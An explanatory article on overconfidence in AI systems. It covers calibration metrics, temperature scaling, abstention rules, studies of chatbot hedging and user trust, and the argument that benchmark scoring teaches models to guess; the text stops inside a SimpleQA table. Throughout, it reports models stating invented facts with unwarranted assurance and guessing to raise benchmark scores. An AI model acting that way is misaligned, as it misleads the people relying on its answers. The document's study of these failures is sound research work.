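# Overconfidence in AI systems and knowing the limits of their competence

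## What confidence, calibration and abstention mean

An AI system is overconfident when its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right, is higher than its accuracy. A driving system whose training data held no rain may drive through heavy rain as fast as it would on a dry road. A chatbot asked for an obscure researcher's birthday may make up an exact date. Neither system gives any warning of the error, so the passenger and the reader cannot tell where its competence ends. Research on the problem aims for calibration, which is confidence that matches accuracy, and abstention, which means declining to answer, replying "I don't know" or handing the decision to someone else.

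The invented birthday is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict a large body of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, developers then shape the models' behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards. The downpour is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then has to drive through a Boston winter. A single input unlike anything in the training data is an out-of-distribution input. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it.

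### Where to look for confidence

A system's confidence can show up in four places, which do not always match. One is the output probabilities. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, scores each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A language model does the same for the next word or piece of a word, so its probabilities depend on phrasing as well as truth. Rudner and Toner point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both correct replies to a question about the capital of France. A model that splits its probability between them can look less certain of the fact than it is.

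A user can also ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right, or judge its confidence from its wording. A hedge, such as "I think" or "might", marks doubt and conveys a rough probability without a number. Finally, a user can ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If four replies out of five give the same birthday, the agreement is 80%. Five replies allow only steps of 20 points, so this measure is coarse, and a model can repeat one false date five times. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares stated probabilities with agreement and treats neither as a trustworthy probability scale, because models often misjudge the probabilities they state and the precision of agreement depends on the number of replies collected.

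Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, observe that the signals often give inconsistent results. Several also require access to a model's internals or many repeated runs, which is impractical with commercial models that offer only text. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is incomplete unless it specifies the signal, because the model's stated number may be far too high while its internal probabilities are reasonable, or the other way round.

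### Calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition that most later work uses. A system is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a fraction p of its answers are correct. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Rudner and Toner illustrate the practical value with a system that reads eye scans. A 0.1% chance of disease and a 30% chance both fall under "probably healthy", but a doctor would order very different follow-up tests for each.

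Nobody can check calibration on a single answer, because one answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

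Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 95% confidence, and 40 of them are right, so its accuracy is 80%, 15 points below its confidence. It gives the other 50 at 60% confidence, and 30 are right, so the gap is zero. Each group has half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points. On a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, the 60% group is on the diagonal and the 95% group is below it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence.

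An average error of 7.5 points sounds milder than it is, because all of the error is in the answers a user would be most inclined to trust. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 15 points in the example. This may be the more relevant figure for high-risk uses.

A system's calibration also depends on the questions it is asked. Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for answers and a number for their confidence in each. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, appeared well calibrated on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with an expected calibration error of 3.5%. It appeared very overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where its error was 70.5% and it answered about a fifth of the questions correctly.

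### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence in neural networks a well-known problem. Their results are dated, since they concern the image and document classifiers of 2017, but the method they proposed is still in use. They compared LeNet, a small network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, then a modern design, on small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Most of the other systems they tested had calibration errors between 4% and 10%.

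"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that calibration was worse in larger networks and in networks trained with less regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely). It proposed a mechanism but did not claim to have proved the cause. Training rewards a network for putting high probability on the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

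Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence with a single number, the temperature T. Every score is divided by T before the classifier turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores for an image are 4 for "car", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "bicycle". With T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probability of "car" is 87%. With T = 2 it is 67%. A very high temperature makes the three labels almost equally likely, and a temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident. "Car" remains the most likely label throughout, so temperature scaling changes the classifier's confidence without changing its answers or accuracy.

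The chosen T is the value that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on labelled examples the network did not see in training. With this T, the expected calibration error of the ResNet above fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Corrections with many parameters did no better and sometimes much worse, because they fitted chance patterns in a small sample.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test for probability forecasts that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. They note that the popular scikit-learn software library now includes the method and that nearly all language models have a temperature setting, though people mostly adjust it by hand to make text more or less random. They also warn that if the labelled sample is so small that the classifier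 happens to get every example right, the fitting procedure pushes confidence towards certainty and makes overconfidence worse.

Guo and colleagues (2017) assumed that the examples used to fit the temperature, T, come from the same source as the cases the system will meet later. This is the larger limitation, because a temperature fitted on data from dry roads may not correct the system's confidence on wet ones.

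### Discrimination

A system that attaches 70% confidence to every question and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of zero. But its confidence can't help a user identify the wrong answers, because every answer gets the same number. The system lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a calibrated model may capture its average error rate without indicating which particular answers are errors.

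The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you win, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 1 means you always win, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The system that gives 70% to everything scores 0.5 because every bet is a tie.

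By contrast, the earlier system with answers at 95% and 60% confidence is badly calibrated at the top, but its right answers tend to have higher confidence, giving an AUROC of about 0.62. Relabeling every 95% as 80% reduces the expected calibration error from 7.5 points to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.62, because the order of the answers has not changed. The corrected confidence matches the system's average accuracy but is no better at flagging its mistakes. Temperature scaling has the same limitation for yes-or-no questions, where it cannot change the order. When questions have more than two possible answers, it can shift the order of different questions somewhat, but it is not designed to do so.

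Real systems show this gap too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports on open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was poorly calibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models from October 2026, temperature scaling repaired the overall calibration of every model in one family, including one that had been underconfident. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the systems, which is good but not perfect. Four of 728 Portuguese answers with a confidence of 1.00 were wrong. Allowing for rounding, this is compatible with sound calibration, but it shows that a confidence of 1.00 does not guarantee a correct answer.

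### Abstention

Evaluating a system that can decline to answer requires two figures. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10% (6 of 60). Either figure alone is easy to improve. For example, a system that answers only its easiest question may have a selective risk of zero, but it would be useless.

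The idea of abstaining is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and gave separate weights to a correct reading, an error and a rejection. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, then derived the best possible rule for rejecting and the general relation between errors and rejections. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection c, which lies between them. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when this is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it should answer only when p is above 80%. Above that threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, it makes no difference to the decision whether the probability is 88% or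 96%. On a question with two possible answers, c has to be below 0.5, because otherwise a blind guess does at least as well as declining.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the confidence values are true probabilities, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) stress in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The 50 answers at 95% confidence show what happens otherwise. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of 0.1, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. It therefore answers all 50 and gets 10 wrong, for a total penalty of 10. Rejecting all 50 would have given a total of 5, so following the rule with overconfident values doubled the penalty.

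*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) has the user set a maximum error rate instead of costs, partly because costs, such as that of an autopilot disengaging, are hard to specify. The method ranks labelled examples by confidence, then searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical bound on the error under the target, while keeping coverage as high as it can. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it held the error to 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the time. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. This method too assumes that later images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

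Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs only a good ranking of answers, whereas Chow's rule needs the probabilities themselves. So poor discrimination hurts abstention even when calibration is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average it found in the literature. With that signal, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

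### Doubt that more data would remove

Low confidence can have different causes, which call for different responses. Some doubt is inherent in the question. A camera image of a child standing at the kerb may not show whether the child will step into the road, and more images of the same kind would not help. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term ambiguity for cases where a system cannot determine the right answer from the information it has. The system may need another measurement, or its model may be too simple to capture the pattern, in which case a better model would help but more examples would not.

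Other doubt comes from gaps in the training data, and more data does reduce it. Hendrickx and colleagues call the extreme case novelty, an input too different from anything in the training set. Heavy rain is novel to the driving system that trained without it, and training on footage of rain would reduce the doubt. Doubt about an obscure birthday is similar, because the date is definite and one reliable document would settle it.

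You can't tell from a confidence figure of 60% whether the system lacks data or faces uncertainty that more data won't reduce. An engineer who treats all low confidence as a shortage of data will collect more footage of children at kerbs and find the system as unsure as before, when the better response was for the car to slow down.

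## How an answer that always sounds sure misleads its readers

People judge a statement partly by how sure the speaker seems. When a pharmacist answers one question immediately but says "let me check" to the next, the customer learns which answer to rely on. This works because most people sound less sure when they know less. If a speaker sounds equally sure regardless of how much they know, listeners lose this signal and usually can't tell that they have lost it.

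A confident tone is useful evidence that an answer is right only if a chatbot uses it much more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right. If it states 95% of its right answers without hedging but only 30% of its wrong ones, 76% of its unhedged answers are right. If it instead states 90% of its wrong answers without hedging, only 51% of its unhedged answers are right, so the tone is almost no help in judging them. Similarly, a smooth ride in a self-driving car trained without rain is no evidence that the car can handle a wet road.

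### How rarely the wording marks a guess

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models hedge without being asked to. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model received 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the detail that identifies the subject. For instance, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers this has to guess which chief is meant.

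The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to complete questions. The models stated their assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Across the complete and incomplete versions of the questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Nearly all of these were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used words such as "definitely". Guessing made little difference to how often the models hedged. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

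The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the hedges carried some information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. But about 44% of all answers were wrong, so an unhedged answer was only about four percentage points less likely to be wrong than the average answer. The AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

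The study has several weaknesses. Sadi and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging. The raters could see which version of a question the model had received. Their agreement on the wording was mediocre until they reread the definitions and scored it again. An audit then found that they had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team recoded 247 replies as abstentions. Many such replies contain phrases like "I'm not sure", so the recoding probably affected the hedging figures as well as the error rates. The raters also put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so 75.3% somewhat overstates the share of errors that came with no sign of doubt. That figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. I would put more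 weight on the weak link between wording and accuracy than on the exact percentage.

None of the five was a proprietary system. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers leading chatbots. Full Fact's staff asked them the same questions every day for ten weeks and hand-marked the replies to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

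When an answer states an English rule as if it applied everywhere, the error is the missing caveat, and a reader in Scotland sees no reason to check. Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, which it defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across phrasings. Someone who asks only once can't see that the answer varies. The charity tested answers rather than readers, so its report can't show how many people such answers misled.

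### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared a model's own confidence with the confidence that readers place in it. The researchers took the model's confidence from its internal probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen option. For short trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

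Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not these numbers, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The main experiments had 301 participants, each of whom judged 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 supplied the multiple-choice answers, and GPT-4o mini, which the paper labels GPT-4o, supplied the trivia answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%.

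Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when given the explanations that the models wrote by default. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this task, GPT-3.5's internal probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.75, while readers scored 0.59. The probabilities therefore contained information about the model's errors that its explanations left out.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
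|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Longer explanations made this worse, because readers took length as a sign of competence whether or not the answer was right. In a further experiment, the models wrote long explanations (a median of 115 words), short ones, and bare statements that gave only the answer and how certain the model was (a median of nine words). Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least. The extra text did not help them spot errors, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

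In the same experiment, each explanation opened with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. No participant used a system that did this. The researchers instead kept only the ratings in which the wording a reader saw happened to match. In that subset, calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

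These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. But even averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.65 and the calibration error 20.3 points, both better than with default explanations.

Judging the model more accurately did not lead participants to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answers, which matched the model's in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped them see that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to correct it. Readers in that position gain only if they can look the matter up, ask someone else or leave the question open.

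### Saying "I don't know" when an answer is on offer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people leave a question unanswered. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult a language model.

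The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that, with AI advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are all in the paper, but they come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest across the five experiments. An earlier version of the same experiment found a fall from 36% to 6%, and the experiment that measured confidence found one from 17% to 1%. The accuracy figures pool the three later experiments. In all five, people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know".

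The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly deferring to a reliable tool, so they picked details that online text rarely mentions and used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got them wrong. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much chatbots affect people's accuracy in general.

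In four of the five experiments, participants saw stored answers from the model, whose tone revealed little about whether they were right. When asked on three occasions what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the model gave three different answers, a 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo Giulia and a vintage Fiat 600, and stated each as fact. The correct answer is a 2008 Toyota Aygo. Anyone who had seen all three replies would have known that the model was guessing, but each participant saw only one.

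Participants followed this advice closely. Two of the 18 stored answers (a white uniform and a green turtle) are acceptable under the paper's scoring key, so someone who always copied the model would have been right about 11% of the time. Participants with AI advice and no money at stake were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% without advice. Some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without the advice.

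People were more confident with AI advice, even though they were right less often. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI advice rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average and were right on 28% of questions, so on average they were close to calibrated. With AI advice and no money at stake, they rated their confidence at 76 and were right on 10%.

The last three experiments also tested whether money would restore caution. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know", so answering paid off only when they were more than 50% sure. In the first of the three, the money had no clear effect on how often people said "I don't know". The next one repeated the payment rule beside every question, and the share of "I don't know" responses among people with AI advice rose from 2% to 8%. Among people without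 advice, it was 41% under the same rule. By my calculation, people with advice lost about six cents per question on average, and those without it lost about half a cent.

In the final experiment, the advice appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, much as search engines now show AI summaries. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. So the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult the model.

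These experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from the assured tone, because Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice and had no group that saw the same wrong answers with a hedge. They acknowledge that people may have trusted the AI, felt that an answer on the screen made it easier to commit, or stopped thinking because the reply read smoothly. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers lower their estimates when an explanation opens with "I am not sure", which suggests that tone accounts for part of the effect.

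### Speed and presumed ability

People judge how confident an AI system is even when it uses no words. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the person and the robot were equally fast and accurate.

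Observers gave higher confidence ratings when the choice was quick, the images were easy and the choice was right. These cues make sense for people, who tend to slow down when unsure. But observers rated the robot as more confident than the person, by 54 to 46, although the two behaved alike. The gap reappeared when the researchers called the system a "computer algorithm", and again when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. It was not statistically significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face, where people may expect less of a machine.

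A later experiment traced the gap to beliefs about ability. Observers first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after every choice. Then both algorithms were right 65% of the time, and the feedback stopped. Observers still rated the one with the better record as more confident. They had carried over a belief about its ability to cases where that belief no longer held. Similarly, a passenger who has had a hundred good rides in dry weather might read confidence into the car's behaviour in a storm.

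Applying these results to chatbots requires an inference, because the observers watched choices and read no text. Rating a machine as confident is also different from believing it. One of the experiments does connect the two, since participants were more willing to change their own choice on an algorithm's advice than on another person's.

Speed is a less straightforward cue with chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* describes a study in which 240 people received replies after delays of 2 to 20 seconds. Those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the AI as more thoughtful and useful than those who waited 2, even when the content was identical. Readers may therefore trust a quick reply because it looks confident, or a slow one because it looks careful. The researchers had set the delays themselves, so the length of the wait was unrelated to the quality of the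 answer.

### Whether users learn to discount assured answers

One objection is that people adapt. Most users have caught a chatbot in a mistake, and anyone who knows that it always sounds sure can ignore its tone. There is some reason to expect this. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when averaging it with their own would be more accurate.

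Their own results partly support the objection. With money at stake, participants consulted the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders) and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. So people can be more cautious when they have a reason to be. But they still did worse than people without AI advice, who were right 27% of the time, and in the experiment that measured confidence, the money did not significantly lower the confidence of those with advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI grew more confident even after it had made errors.

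Colombatto and Fleming's observers did learn from a track record, which also supports the objection. However, they had feedback after every choice, and they learned only a general impression of each algorithm. Few users get such feedback. A person who asks a chatbot for an obscure researcher's birthday and gets the wrong date will probably never find out, and so won't learn from the error to be more careful.

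Even the right discount would not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because it applies to every answer alike. The results for GPT-4o mini come close to this case. Readers' calibration error was 16.5 points, close to the model's own 14.1, but their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.59 against the model's 0.78. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

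None of these studies followed people over months of ordinary use, so users may learn more from long experience than from a single session. They would have to learn where a particular system tends to fail, for example on recent rule changes or obscure names, and that knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

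## The view that tests teach models to guess

Chatbots seldom say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, so readers have to judge them by their tone. One explanation is that developers train and choose them using tests on which "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. They revised the argument and added experiments on newer models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

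The 2025 version opens with a question about its first author: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" The prompt told DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that makes up dates, and that the usual tests then give developers little reason to replace the made-up dates with "I don't know".

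### Why pretraining produces false statements

A model that learns from false text will repeat some of it, but Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model fitted to error-free text should still be expected to produce certain kinds of falsehood. The proof has to account for a few models that never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that only copies out documents from its training data. Both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen.

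The proof rests on the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It turns the model into a judge and gives the judge a test. Half of the test consists of valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Otherwise the judge rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

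error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test. If there are 1,000 possible errors, each one makes up 1 in 2,000 of the test items. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000, so the model writes any error the judge accepts at least twice as often as that error appears in the test.

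The judge can also err by rejecting valid statements. Suppose it rejects 30% of the valid text, which is 15% of the test. If a model matches its source, about 30% of its output will also be statements below the cutoff. Each of these statements is improbable, so if there are few valid statements compared with possible errors, valid statements can make up only a small part of that 30%, and the rest is false.

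The first correction, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, is small for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the correction is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The second correction, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the source text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave these statements too much probability could improve its training score by scaling all their probabilities down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one cutoff. It also doesn't measure how often the model's answers are right.

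For example, suppose the source text always gives the correct birthday, but this person's birthday was not in the model's training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies every false date correctly but misclassifies the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Two replies are valid (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 are false, so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and δ is zero. The bound therefore implies an error rate of at least 99.5% for the model, whose actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

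### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the share of observations that occur only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the record only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

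The same reasoning leads to the paper's best-known prediction. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The errors fall mainly on people whose birthdays never appeared, since a model could memorise the birthdays that appeared once. The prediction assumes that questions about each person come up as often as they do in the training data, so it doesn't mean that the model will give false birthdays for 20% of all people.

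The exact theorem is weaker than the slogan when data are scarce. It subtracts a further term that depends on the number of training examples, N:

(35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N

With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the term falls to 1.5 points and the minimum error rate rises to about 18%. Both figures assume δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for facts of this kind.

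It also accounts for some things that models get right. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in any large body of text. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

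Invented references to books and articles are a well-known kind of hallucination, but the theorem explains them less well, because authors publicise their work and a typical reference appears in many places. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it means that facts seen once explain only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles poorly compared with a database. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proposes instead that hallucination results from limits on storage.

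Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it replied 2 or 3. The question contains all the information needed, but language models process text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and got it right. The 2025 paper also lists distribution shift as a cause of errors but doesn't analyze it formally. The driving system trained without rain is an example of distribution shift, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that the questions a model gets in use resemble those in its training data.

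### Why guessing pays on a benchmark

Post-training could replace the invented birthday with "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods reduce hallucination. They argue that it persists because of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is right with probability p therefore averages p points by answering and none by abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing never lowers the score and raises it on average.

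Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but when they lack the answer to a question, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses. The model that guesses will rank higher on nearly every benchmark, although most users would be better off with the one that abstains. A road test for self-driving cars that counted only completed journeys would have the same flaw. A car trained without rain would get zero for pulling over in a downpour, the same as for crashing, so driving on would give it the best expected score.

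Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models) in June 2025 to see how common this kind of scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks used across the four leaderboards give no credit for "I don't know".

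| How the benchmark scores an answer | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Match with a reference answer in mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks on whether the output follows instructions | IFEval | None |
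| Tests on whether a software fix works | SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

The survey is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards themselves. HELM's organisers also run a safety leaderboard, which includes a social bias test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Still, the survey's ten evaluations include many of those whose results OpenAI and Google published with their own models at the time.

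Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this is no substitute for penalising wrong answers. A model that invented every answer and stated 0% confidence in each would have a calibration error of zero, even though every answer was false. Some users also ignore low-confidence warnings.

### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the first version of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. This is the set of short factual questions on which GPT-4o was overconfident. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half of them.

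Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. In another version, they told the model in the prompt that only right answers earned credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| Comparison on SimpleQA | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, scoring unstated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
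| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
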